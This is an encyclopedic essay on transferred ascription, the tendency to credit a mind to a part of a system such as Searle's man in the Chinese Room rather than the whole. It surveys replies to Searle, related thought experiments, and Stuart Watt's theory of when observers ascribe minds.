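# Transferred ascription: crediting a mind to a part when the whole is hard to see as minded

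## The Chinese Room and the question of which thing has the mind

Transferred ascription means crediting a mind to one part of a system instead of the whole, when the observer finds the whole hard to see as minded. Someone who cannot believe that a room, a machine or a crowd thinks may readily believe that somebody inside it does. The topic lies between the philosophy of mind and the psychology of how people judge other minds. Its clearest example is the Chinese Room thought experiment.

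In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and doubts that he could tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. People outside pass in a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape alone. They then pass in a third batch, with more English rules for handing back certain shapes in response to others. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program".

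The odd vocabulary comes from software that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories, using stored background information about, for instance, restaurants. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, most readers will answer no, though the story leaves this out, and Schank's program could print the same answer.

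In the room, Searle gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that his Chinese answers match those of a native speaker. The people outside also send him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers in both languages seem equally good to them, but he understands the English and is only moving shapes about when he answers in Chinese.

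Searle concludes that he understands no Chinese, and that a computer running the same program understands none either, since it has nothing that he lacks. His target is what he calls strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, boils the reasoning down to three steps:

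1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The argument works only if Searle himself is the system that runs the program. That is a natural way to describe the scene, but there are others.

### The candidates

The man is one candidate for having the mind. He is awake, he has hands and a face, and nobody doubts that he thinks, but he doesn't understand Chinese. Another is the rulebook, which contains the instructions for producing the right answers but does nothing by itself. A third is the whole room, meaning the man together with the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stocks of symbols. The room turns Chinese questions into Chinese answers, but it is hard to see a room as having a mind.

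Schank was inconsistent about whether the computer or the program understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the title of a paper he published in 1978 credits his group's computer with understanding, while in the body he credits the program. Some of Searle's critics give the systems reply, which is that the whole room understands Chinese. A few others credit a further entity that the running program creates.

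Accounts of the Chinese Room differ on where the people outside put the mind before anyone opens the door. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, they suppose that there is a Chinese speaker in the room. In *Seeing things as people*, Stuart Watt's (1998) doctoral thesis on how people come to credit things with minds, the observer outside believes that the room understands Chinese. People who suppose that there is a Chinese speaker inside have already credited a part, an occupant they have never seen. When the door opens, they learn that they were wrong about what the occupant knows, but they don't move any credit away from the room. Only people who had credited the room itself could do that.

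Searle's wording suggests that an observer would credit the unseen occupant with understanding Chinese, since he remarks that nobody looking at his answers could tell that *he* speaks no Chinese. In an earlier example, from 1948, the mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program written in plain English for a person to carry out by hand, without needing to know the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that somebody who saw only the moves might well think that someone in the room was a very good chess player.

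### Having a mind and getting credit for one

Whether the man, the rulebook or the room understands Chinese is a separate question from which of them an onlooker will say understands it, and the answers can differ. Ascription is the onlooker's act of crediting something with a mind or a mental state, rightly or wrongly. A commuter who says that the ticket machine hates her has ascribed hatred to it, but that doesn't make the machine hate her.

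Searle insists that whether people ascribe a mind to something is a separate question from whether it has one. People say that an automatic door knows when to open, or that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. He thinks they talk this way because tools are extensions of human purposes, and that such talk doesn't show that doors or thermostats have minds. He argues that if the line between the mental and the non-mental depended only on the observer, an observer could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as minded.

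Watt studies how people decide whether a thing has a mind, and he acknowledges that this approach doesn't establish whether it has one. Most of the evidence on transferred ascription also concerns how people make this judgment. Even if an experiment showed beyond doubt that people attribute a mind to the man and not to the room, the room might still understand Chinese.

The Turing test, which Turing proposed in 1950, does not fit neatly under either of the two questions. An interviewer puts questions to a computer and a human being without knowing which is which. *Chinese Room Argument*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Turing's conclusion that if the interviewer cannot tell them apart by their answers after a decent interval, we would be warranted in thinking that the computer thinks. If she asks both for a line of verse and cannot tell which line the person wrote, the verse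 gives her no grounds for crediting one author with thought and not the other. Turing offered no theory of what thought is, only a procedure for deciding when to ascribe it, and the procedure depends on the interviewer not seeing what is answering her. Watt describes the Chinese Room as a version of the Turing test in which Searle has broken the rules by telling us what is going on inside.

Anthropomorphism partly explains why people would ascribe minds to rooms or ticket machines. Watt defines it as the natural human tendency to ascribe human characteristics, especially mental ones, to things that aren't human. People see faces in trains and vacuum cleaners, and sometimes paint faces on them.

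The philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms describe more exactly what changes when people stop seeing something this way. Taking the intentional stance towards a thing means predicting it by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Taking the physical stance means predicting it from its physical make-up, and taking the design stance means predicting it from what its parts are for. Watt gives the example of a thermostat. Someone who asks whether the thermostat thinks it is too cold has taken the intentional stance. Someone who asks whether it is switched on may want to know the same thing but has taken the physical stance, and that question would make no literal sense if asked about a person.

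Readers of the Chinese Room thought experiment take the intentional stance towards the man without noticing. They find it much harder to take that stance towards the room after reading about the paper and ink inside it.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Transferred ascription therefore requires a whole that the observer has trouble seeing as minded, although its behaviour might otherwise have led the observer to ascribe some mentality to it. It also requires a compatible part, one the observer can readily see as minded, usually because it resembles the observer. For human observers, a human being is about as compatible as a part can be. Watt writes that an observer who finds out about Searle-in-the-room, the usual name for the man inside, will tend to ascribe mentality to him "in preference to" the room.

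"In preference to" could mean three things, from weakest to strongest. The contrast claim is that observers credit the part with more mind than the whole. The inhibition claim is that noticing a minded part makes observers credit the whole with less mind. The transfer claim is that failing to credit the whole with a mind makes observers credit the part with more.

Some invented numbers help to separate them. Suppose volunteers rate how much of a mind something has, from 0 to 10. They first exchange messages with the closed room and rate it. They also watch the man sorting symbols at a desk somewhere else and rate him, without knowing that he has anything to do with the room. Then the experimenter opens the door, the volunteers see the man working inside, and they rate both the room and the man again.

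| Invented ratings (0 to 10) | Door closed | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| The room as a whole | 6 | 2 |
| The man | 7 | 9 |

The right-hand column, where the man has 9 and the room has 2, is enough to support the contrast claim. But that gap is easy to get, because an adult human will outscore almost any room. The same gap would appear if the volunteers had given the room a 2 from the start and never changed any of their ratings.

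The inhibition claim concerns the room's rating, which falls from 6 to 2 with the door open. But the open door shows the volunteers both that there is a man inside and that the answers come from someone looking up shapes in a book. The book alone might account for the whole drop. To test this, the experimenter would need another room, where the door opens on a rack of relays that follows the same rules with nobody present. If the volunteers also lower that room's rating to 2, the man made no difference. If they lower it only to 4, the further two-point drop in the man's room would look like the effect of a minded part.

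The transfer claim predicts the rise in the man's score from 7 to 9, but this result too has an ordinary explanation, since people may think more highly of somebody after watching him do a difficult job well. To separate the two explanations, researchers could put the same man, doing the same job, inside another whole that volunteers still credit with a mind after seeing him. If he scores 9 in the room and 7 in the other whole, the volunteers' refusal to credit the room with a mind is a plausible cause of the difference. A score of 9 in both would count against transfer.

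The claims differ in how much they assert about causes, and a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. If volunteers lowered their rating of the room from 9 to 8 because they had noticed the man, and rated him at 7, that would show inhibition without any contrast. The more likely mistake, though, is to infer a transfer from a large contrast.

### Mind in general and understanding Chinese

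The discussion so far has treated "mind" as a single quantity that an observer can assign to one thing or another. The Chinese Room doesn't quite fit that picture. Observers credit the man with a mind in general, since he understands English, follows instructions and presumably gets bored. But they don't credit him with understanding Chinese, which is what the room appeared to do, because Searle has told them that he doesn't. So when observers deny that the room understands Chinese, they don't credit that understanding to the man instead.

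Searle encounters this when he discusses a variant in which the man is inside a robot. He writes that "the only real locus of intentionality is the man", where intentionality is the feature of beliefs, desires and similar states by which they are about something. In the same sentence he adds that the man has none of the relevant states. The man doesn't see what comes into the robot's eyes or intend to move its arm. Searle therefore credits only the man with a mind, but not for anything the robot seemed to be seeing or doing.

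Watt and Searle also disagree about what readers' intuitions concern. Searle's argument is about understanding, and it relies only on the fact that he understands English and not Chinese. Watt thinks the intuitions have little to do with language and concern mentality in general, which would explain why people so easily retell the story as one about consciousness. Searle's later work gives Watt some support. In 2010 Searle restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness and intentionality, a shift that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the original argument does not directly support. If the reaction were strictly about understanding Chinese, it would be a little surprising that it extended so easily to consciousness. Still, one philosopher's restatement is weak evidence of how readers in general react.

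The difference matters most for the transfer claim. Before volunteers know anything about a room, they will probably rate how much of a mind the man has near 10, not at the invented 7. That leaves the rating almost no room to rise. His rating for understanding Chinese starts at 0 and stays there. A fair test would need either a part whose mind people are unsure about, such as an animal or a simple robot, or a state that the man might or might not have, such as meaning what the answers say.

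## Thought experiments: how verdicts move when the room is altered

Philosophers have altered the Chinese Room while leaving its answers as good as before. They have put the man inside a robot, had him operate valves and water pipes, made him memorise the rulebook, and shrunk him until he fits between two neurons. Since the outward behaviour stays the same, any change in where people place the mind must come from the system's form or its description.

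### A machine with nobody inside

The oldest case, from Gottfried Leibniz's *Monadology* (1714), has no man inside running the machine. Leibniz imagined a machine built to think and feel, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the visitor would find only parts working on one another and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to a simple substance, which has no parts, rather than to a machine or any other compound.

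Leibniz's mill contains no compatible part. The cogs resemble the visitor no more than the building does, so Leibniz put the mind in something the visitor could never find. This matters for the inhibition claim because Leibniz denied that the whole had a mind after looking only at the machinery, without noticing a minded part. If readers of the Chinese Room also deny that the room has a mind, the man inside may have little to do with their verdict.

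Touring a brain would not reveal a mind either. The encyclopedia suggests imagining a brain enlarged until we can walk between its neurons. We would see squirts of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries signals between neurons, but nothing that explains conscious experience. Anyone who thinks that brains produce minds, as Searle does, must accept that such an inspection can miss a mind.

### The systems reply and the memorised rulebook

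People who give the systems reply leave the room as it is and attribute understanding to the whole room, comparing the man inside to a computer's central processor. Searle was embarrassed even to answer this. He could not see how a person could fail to understand Chinese while "the conjunction of that person and bits of paper" understood it, and he thought the idea would appeal only to someone in the grip of an ideology.

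Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and symbols and do all the calculations in his head, so that he can work outdoors. The man still understands no Chinese, and Searle argues that the system doesn't either, because everything in the system is now in him.

When the man memorises the rules and works outdoors, an onlooker is more likely to focus on him, because there is no longer a room to credit with understanding. In the original scene, she could say that the system understands and point to something bigger than the man. Now she can point only to him, and he will tell her in English that he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. People are also used to finding one mind per body, and here there is one body.

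Some supporters of the systems reply argued that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that the two have little to do with each other. Searle replied that they aren't remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He regarded the Chinese subsystem as merely a part of the English one, doing meaningless work by following rules in English. He also thought the reply would credit far too many things with understanding. If a certain input and output with a program in between were enough, his stomach might qualify, since at some level of description it processes information too.

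According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block compare the memorised room to a case of multiple personality, in which two people share one head and each speaks only one language. The English speaker can truthfully report that he doesn't understand the Chinese, but his report is no evidence about the other person.

The computer scientist John McCarthy liked Searle's modified version. In his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), he wrote that the man would be running an interpreter, which computers do all the time. An interpreter is a program that carries out another program's instructions. It can run a chess program without containing anything about chess, so a programmer would expect the man not to know Chinese.

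Moving the man outdoors changed the scene more than the argument, because both sides could say about him what they had said about the room.

### Giving the room a body

In the robot reply, researchers at Yale proposed instead putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. They would credit this robot with genuine understanding. A robot that walks about and hammers nails is much easier to see as minded than a room.

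Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from its camera, and some of those he hands out drive its motors, but he doesn't know this. He calls himself the robot's homunculus, after the little man inside the head in naive theories of perception, though unlike that little man, he doesn't know what is going on. He denies that the robot has any intentional states.

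We can learn more about how observers judge from Searle's answer to a more elaborate robot. It has a brain-shaped computer in its skull, programmed with all the synapses of a human brain, and it behaves just like a person. Searle agrees that we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit the robot with intentionality, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But if we learned that a man inside was producing all of its behaviour by matching symbols under rules, he argues, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

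This comes close to the inhibition claim, since we credit the robot with less once we discover the man. But we would discover the rules along with the man, and Searle adds that we would stop assuming intentionality as soon as we knew that a formal program produced the behaviour. By his own account, then, the robot would lose credit even without a man inside. He contrasts the robot with apes and dogs, which we readily credit with mental states because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because we can see that they are made of stuff similar to ours, with eyes, a nose and skin.

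Searle may be wrong about how people would react. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether someone would stop crediting a longtime spouse with a mind after learning that the spouse was an android. It also cites the psychologist Steven Pinker on a television story whose hero begins a romance with a woman he knows from the start is an android. The writer must have expected viewers to follow the story, but a script isn't evidence of what they would do.

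The philosopher Margaret Boden argued against Searle that people, not their brains, understand English and see bean sprouts, though they need brains to do either. In her view, asking whether Searle-in-the-robot understands makes the same mistake as treating the brain as the thing that is intelligent. She also pointed out that the man, unlike a computer's processor, is a conscious agent. When he replaces the processor, readers can imagine the point of view of a component.

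The robot and Searle, who is inside it, could give different answers to the same question. In the encyclopedia's example, someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, and it answers "My old friend Shakey". If someone telephoned Searle and asked him in English, he might say he sees the same four walls. If the robot then smashes much of Tokyo while Searle follows his instructions, he isn't guilty of the destruction. So even readers who think the man has the only mind in the machine are unlikely to credit him with the robot's acts.

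### From water pipes to a living brain

Another group of critics proposed a program that copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. Searle replaced the computer with water pipes operated by the man in the room. The man looks up which valves to open, each connection corresponds to a synapse, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thought it was clear that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He also rejected the idea that the two understand it together, because the man could in principle run the whole system of pipes in his imagination.

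As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the verdict now rests on the old idea, from Leibniz's mill, that waterworks don't understand things. The man's ignorance no longer settles much, because he only helps a physical process along.

In his 1980 commentary on Searle's article, the philosopher John Haugeland replaced the man in the room with a demon in a living brain. He imagined a woman whose neurons can no longer pass signals to one another. A tiny, extremely fast demon stimulates each neuron exactly when its neighbours would have done so, and she goes on talking as before. Haugeland attributed the mind to the woman rather than the demon, regardless of what the demon understood. Searle agreed, saying that her neurons still had the right causal powers and only needed some help.

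Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, seized on that answer. In 1981 he and Dennett reprinted Searle's article in their anthology *The Mind's I*, followed by a commentary in which Hofstadter described such thought experiments as machines with control knobs. He named five knobs and set them differently for Searle's room and Haugeland's brain.

| Knob | Searle's room | Haugeland's brain |
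|---|---|---|
| What the system consists of | Paper and symbols | Neurons and chemicals |
| What it copies from a human mind | Concepts and ideas | The firing of neurons |
| Size of the system | A room | A brain |
| Size of the worker | A human being | Minute |
| Speed of the worker | One step every few seconds | Dazzlingly fast |

An author could turn the knobs a little at a time and move from the room to the brain by steps, with no obvious point at which understanding would begin. Hofstadter also let readers view the scene from the level of the worker or the level of the system. In the room, Searle wants us to listen to the man and ignore any claims made in the Chinese answers. In the brain, he listens to the woman and ignores the demon, who could protest as truthfully as the man that he understands nothing. Hofstadter asked which level Searle wants us to identify with, because it seemed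 to change from one case to the other.

Hofstadter also suggested why readers follow Searle in the first case. The man is our size, speaks our language and works at roughly our speed, while the room's answers would arrive unbearably slowly and in a script that most of Searle's readers can't read. This explanation is close to the idea of a compatible part. Hofstadter adds that changing the settings can make the part less compatible and the whole more compatible.

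But Searle can explain his two verdicts without appealing to viewpoints. He thinks neurons have the causal powers needed for a mind and paper doesn't, so his verdict depends only on the first of the five knobs. Both explanations fit the two cases equally well. To distinguish them, someone would have to turn only the first knob.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had already proposed a similar case in 1980, in which surgeons replace more and more of a person's brain cells with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. On Searle's view, he wrote, the person would keep talking as before but would eventually "stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn meant this result to look absurd, but someone who already believes that meaning depends on the brain's material could accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variation in which a patient called Otto has artificial neurons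 that Searle controls by radio from the Chinese Room, though neither of them knows it. As Otto's disease spreads, Searle takes over more neurons, which raises the question of whether Otto would notice and, if so, when.

Critics have also argued about speed. Dennett held in 1987 that anything too slow to cope with its surroundings isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is. Pinker thought that slowness misleads us. Waving a magnet by hand produces no visible light because the hand is far too slow, but that doesn't disprove the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The philosopher Tim Maudlin agreed that a very slow system could still think. If he and Pinker are right, changing the room's speed could change which mental abilities readers ascribe to it without changing which ones it has.

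Hofstadter's commentary misquotes Searle's "bits of paper" as "a few slips of paper". Searle accused the editors of fabricating the quotation. In a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett admitted the error but denied that it was deliberate. The wording matters because the argument depends on what readers picture. A few slips are easy to dismiss, but a program that could pass for a native speaker would need a great many more.

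### A mind that is neither the man nor the room

Supporters of the virtual mind reply hold that a running program may create a new agent, distinct from the usual candidates, the man and the whole system. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky suggested a version in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such an agent to a character in a video game, who may be stupid or speak only English although neither is true of the console.

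Cole developed the reply by extending the conversation. Searle's example has only a few questions about a restaurant, but a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer questions about its height, where it lives and what it had for breakfast. Searle's memories and opinions would play no part in producing those answers, so if anyone understands the questions, it is someone else.

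To show that the mind isn't the room as a whole either, Cole imagined a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers show one set of memories and beliefs, the Korean answers show another, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. A single thing can't both know Korean and not know it. If there are two minds here, they can't both be identical to the one system that runs them.

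The physicist Roger Penrose imagined a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and found it very hard to believe that some disembodied understanding could attach to a person's work without impinging on that person's own consciousness. Maudlin, on the other side, thinks Searle has never adequately answered the virtual mind reply. Searle did offer a rule of method in 1980, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: "always insist on the first-person point of view". A reader who follows this rule will always look for understanding in the man, because he is the only candidate whose position she can imagine occupying. A virtual mind is perhaps the hardest candidate to picture, as it has no body and no place in the room.

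### A plain fact or an intuition

Several people who commented on Searle's article in 1980 thought he was relying on intuition. Block wrote that the argument "depends for its force on intuitions that certain entities do not think". He thought we should sometimes overrule such intuitions, and might have to revise our concept of understanding if certain robots turned out to be of the same natural kind as people. Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a story built to draw out a particular reaction. Pylyshyn made a similar complaint, and Hofstadter called the article a "religious diatribe against AI".

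Searle answered that it is a plain fact that he doesn't know Chinese, not merely something he feels inclined to say.

This is a good answer about the man, and most of the critics had already conceded the point. But it doesn't show that nothing else in the room understands. For that, Searle relies on the judgments that it is odd to credit understanding to a person combined with bits of paper, and that water pipes clearly understand nothing. Block and Dennett were complaining about this sort of judgment. A few critics doubt even that the man doesn't understand. Larry Hauser, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, objects that Searle concludes he understands nothing because that seems obvious to him. The man might understand Chinese without being aware of it, though that would be a very strange sort of understanding.

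The two sides were no closer in the 1990s. In a letter to The New York Review of Books replying to an article in the issue of 16 November 1995, Dennett described Searle as trusting "bedrock, time-tested intuitions" about consciousness. Dennett expected no solution until somebody showed that a dead obvious intuition was false. In *Response to Searle*, the philosopher David Chalmers remarked that what one person finds obviously true another may find absurd, and complained that Searle had called his claims absurd without examining the arguments for them.

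Pinker liked a science fiction story in which aliens open up human heads, find meat and nothing that looks like their own minds, and can't believe that such creatures think. Leibniz reached the same verdict when he imagined walking through a thinking machine the size of a mill.

### The man as a stand-in

In the more recent *Searle's Inside Man*, the blogger zinbiel argues that the scene contains two cognitive systems, the man and the room, and that Searle uses the man as a proxy for judging the room. To illustrate this, zinbiel gives the room two slots. Questions in Chinese go through the rulebook, and questions in English go straight to the man. If asked in English whether he knows what the conversation has been about, the man might write back that he suspected some kind of language program. If asked the same thing in Chinese, the room replies that of course it knows. Readers adopt the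 man's answer as the verdict on the room, even though it comes entirely from his own brain, without the rulebook.

On this account, readers trust Searle's man because he seems to see everything. Leibniz's visitor may see only part of the mill as he wanders through it, whereas Searle's man carries out every step himself. But he handles the steps one at a time and soon forgets nearly all of them, which zinbiel compares to reviewing a film after watching it one pixel at a time. Although the room can't do anything without him, most of what goes on in his head has nothing to do with the room.

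A crowd of workers would be less convincing than one person in reporting whether the whole system understands. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass numbers to one another and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. Each student saw too little of the process for his opinion of it to matter. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland later proposed many workers in parallel, each doing a tiny share of the job as a neuron does. Searle then imagined a gymnasium full of English speakers and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, insisted that they understand no Chinese either individually or collectively. He presumably had to add "collectively" because no one in the gymnasium can speak for the whole system.

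zinbiel argues that the systems reply does not solve the problem, because Searle's supporters can agree to judge the whole system and still judge it from the man's point of view. If engineers replaced the man with a mechanism, the room's Chinese would be just as good, but readers would no longer have a person inside whose point of view they could take. In effect, zinbiel predicts that the man's presence makes readers less likely to credit the room with a mind, which is the inhibition claim, but offers no measurements of readers to support it.

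In transferred ascription, readers credit the man with a mind instead of the room, whereas the readers zinbiel describes attribute the man's ignorance of Chinese to the room. The same reader could do both, seeing the man's mind as the only real one and then assuming that the room lacks whatever he lacks.

These writers reported their own verdicts on the room and didn't measure anyone else's, and most of them had firm views about whether computers can think. Searle denied understanding to the room, the robot, the pipes and the gymnasium, and allowed it only where living neurons were at work. Hardly anyone changed his verdict because the room had changed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor moved away from his early support for the robot reply, but only to argue that a man following the rules isn't running the program in the relevant sense.

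The cases also change several features at once. Going from Searle's room to Haugeland's brain turns all five knobs and adds a living woman whom nobody would hesitate to credit with a mind. A fairer comparison would change only the man. zinbiel suggests a man with brain damage who follows the rules perfectly but remembers only the last one. A commenter under the post suggests a man who speaks Chinese but still follows the rulebook. The room would give the same answers with either man, so if people who had never heard of strong AI were more willing to credit it with a mind in one case than in the other, the difference between the men would be the most likely reason.

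## A psychological theory of when mind is credited to a part

Hofstadter thought that readers side with the man in the Chinese Room partly because he is their size and speaks their language. Watt's thesis contains a general theory of when people see a mind in something, which explains this tendency in much the same way. The theory starts from a gap in Dennett's account of the intentional stance.

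Dennett says that we predict something from the intentional stance by assuming it is rational and working out what it ought to believe and do. He defends the assumption on evolutionary grounds, since natural selection would have weeded out creatures that weren't fairly rational. Watt objects that this doesn't cover machines, which didn't evolve by natural selection. People don't check whether a vacuum cleaner is rational before they talk about its moods. In Watt's view, anthropomorphism leads them to take the intentional stance, and he treats it as a disposition whose strength varies from case to case.

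Other dispositions push the observer towards the physical stance. Watt treats the stances as competing and assumes for simplicity that an observer takes only one towards a thing at a time. A good physical explanation can therefore lead the observer to stop crediting a thing with a mind, even if its behaviour hasn't changed. *The Naive Psychology Manifesto*, a 1995 report on the same theme, urges researchers in artificial intelligence to study what goes on in people's heads when they see others as having minds.

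### Seven influences on the observer

Watt lists seven factors that affect whether somebody takes the intentional stance.

| Factor | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | How much the thing physically resembles the observer | A robot with a human shape is easier to see as minded than a grey box |
| Familiarity | How well the observer has learned to predict it and get along with it | Someone who lives with a cat credits other cats with more, and even lions |
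| Animation | Whether it moves, and how | People often imitate the movements of Petit Mal, a robot by the artist Simon Penny |
| Structure | What the observer knows or believes is inside it | A gadget seems less clever to an owner who has read how it works |
| Interaction medium | The channel between observer and thing | A teletype link may lead people to expect a machine |
| Social context | The situation they are in | A child at play treats a doll as a person |
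| Predicate | The wording of the question | Asking what a thermostat thinks invites an answer about thoughts |

All seven factors depend on the observer as well as the thing observed. Watt compares the similarity factor to what the biologist Richard Dawkins calls an armpit effect, after an imaginary animal that uses itself as the standard, sniffing its own armpit and being kind to whoever smells the same. If people judge minds this way, which part of a system is compatible depends on who is looking. Watt suggests that a cat may treat its owner as something of a cat. A cat looking into the Chinese Room might take more interest in another cat there than in the man.

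The factors can also conflict. A room rates low on similarity, but its questioners can grow familiar with it over a long conversation, and Watt thinks this familiarity could lead them to credit it with a mind despite its shape. The effect of the medium is harder to predict. Typed messages may suggest a machine, but Watt noted that people had no trouble crediting their e-mail correspondents with minds, because they didn't expect a computer to be writing.

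When Watt wrote, researchers had examined only similarity and familiarity in detail, mainly in a 1993 study by Eddy and colleagues of how people judge animals. The structure factor matters most for transferred ascription, but Watt had only a handful of examples as evidence for it.

### What happens when the observer looks inside

In 1985 the sociologist Steve Woolgar described a device that attaches to a video recorder and cuts out the advertisements during recording. Telling advertisements from programmes looks like intelligent behaviour. But an owner who reads in the instructions that the device detects a particular signal in the broadcast is less inclined to call it intelligent. Watt's explanation is that she now has a better way to predict what the device will do. She can consider whether the signal is present, without supposing that the device knows what an advertisement is.

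As with Leibniz's mill, there is nobody inside whose presence could explain the loss of credit. But the owner may be giving the device less credit because she has learned of a real limitation. If a station left out the signal, the device would let the advertisements through, whereas a person would still recognise them.

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, can accept that kind of correction. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) concerns harder cases, in which internal differences don't affect behaviour. One is the "homunculi-head", a being that looks human but has a crowd of tiny people running it. Some functionalists say that if a valued friend turned out to be one, they wouldn't think the friend any less intelligent, because internal differences matter only if they could affect behaviour.

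Block disagrees. He imagines a machine that looks up each reply in a table covering every possible conversation up to that point. Its answers would be as good as a person's, but Block denies that it would be intelligent. Watt notes that the table would need between 10⁵⁰ and 10¹²⁰ entries, by various estimates, while only about 10¹⁸ seconds have passed since the universe began. Nobody could build such a machine, but Watt accepts that the argument is logically correct. If Block is right, people who withdraw credit after looking inside may sometimes be reasoning well, and we shouldn't treat the structure factor simply as a bias.

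Looking inside doesn't always lower ascription, either. Dennett remarked in 1971 that even the designers of the best chess computers could no longer predict their moves from the design. An engineer with the full circuit diagram can't work through it in time to find the next move, so an opponent does better to ask what a player who wanted to win would do. Watt concludes that people fall back on the intentional stance both when they know too little about a mechanism and when they know more detail than they can use.

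Observers are less likely to ascribe a mind, then, when they have an explanation they can use. The Chinese Room is hard to classify on this account. Nobody could predict the room's next answer by reading its enormous rulebook, so in that respect it resembles the chess computer. But Searle sums up the mechanism in a sentence, as a man matching shapes by rules, and readers may feel that they understand it as well as the owner in Woolgar's example understands her video device. Watt doesn't settle whether feeling that they understand a system is enough to stop observers from taking the intentional stance, or whether they must be able to predict what it will do.

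The room also contains a person, who resembles the observer far more than the room or the rulebook does. In Watt's account, he therefore "acts like a magnet" and the observer takes his point of view. The sociologist Harry Collins had attributed the misleading effect of the Chinese Room to our reluctance to see intelligence in certain kinds of mechanism. Watt thinks this describes the effect quite well but is incomplete. It may explain why readers turn away from the room, but not why they take the man's point of view.

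Watt therefore includes under structure both what the observer knows about the mechanism and her likeness to a person inside it. The second is the similarity factor again, applied to the contents of the room instead of its outside.

### Two meanings of compatibility

Watt says that the structure factor depends on "compatibility", the fit between what an observer understands about the inside of a thing and the mentality she might credit to the whole. For example, a signal detector fits poorly with knowing what an advertisement is, while neurons fit well with holding a conversation, at least for observers who know that people have neurons.

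A part is compatible, by contrast, when the observer can readily see a mind in it. Nobody is tempted to credit a single neuron with a mind, but finding neurons in a person's head doesn't make us doubt that the person has one. The man in the Chinese Room is an ideal recipient, but looking up shapes fits poorly with understanding Chinese. The video device's parts neither fit well with intelligence nor are easy to see as having a mind, so its owner just stops crediting it with intelligence.

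Haugeland's brain, in which a demon stimulates a woman's neurons, differs from Searle's room in both ways. The neurons fit well with her having a mind, and the demon is a less attractive recipient than the man because, as Watt notes, something so tiny and fast isn't quite like a human being. Watt thinks this version is much more convincing than Searle's original, as his theory predicts.

### When the credit should move

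On this theory, an observer should tend to credit a part instead of the whole under four conditions:

1. She knows or believes that the part is there.
2. The part resembles her.
3. Few other parts compete with it.
4. The whole has a form that makes it hard to see as minded.

The first condition requires only a belief, so the people outside the room can meet it by wrongly assuming there is a Chinese speaker inside. The condition also affects whether people credit the room with a mind at all. Watt doubts that the room's answers would ever have convinced someone with Searle's intuitions who had known about the man from the start.

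The memorised rulebook is the extreme case of the third condition, because the man has absorbed everything else in the system. Watt finds it almost impossible to resist identifying with him. Block's homunculi-head is at the other extreme. About a billion tiny people run it, and although each might resemble the observer, none stands out. Block suggested that our doubts about whether the whole has a mind may come from failing to see the forest for the trees.

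Given the fourth condition, the same man should take less credit away from a robot than from a room. Watt notes that, besides changing the shape, the robot reply changes the task from understanding language to seeing. He thinks people find it easier to identify with something that sees.

These conditions predict where the observer will see a mind, but that is only the contrast claim. In a later chapter about theories of the mind, Watt goes further and argues that people can't identify with a whole and its parts at the same time, so if something pushes them away from one, they are "inevitably drawn to the other". This comes close to the transfer claim, since it makes turning away from one the cause of turning towards the other.

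Watt thinks the shift can go in either direction. Someone who studies a brain neuron by neuron finds nothing there to identify with, so she may locate consciousness in the brain as a whole and say that it emerges from the neurons' activity. Watt calls this the radical emergence fallacy.

Watt calls the opposite mistake the consciousness box fallacy. A psychologist draws the mind as a set of boxes, and one of them ends up holding whatever the others can't explain. His examples include the "central executive" that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974 as part of working memory. People find it easier to imagine being the box in charge than being the memory store, and hardest to imagine being the whole system. They also find it easy to imagine being a computer's central processor. Watt links this to the history of computing, because before electronic computers, a "computer" was a person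 who did calculations, and the processor took over that job. Psychologists may still have good experimental reasons for including an executive in their models.

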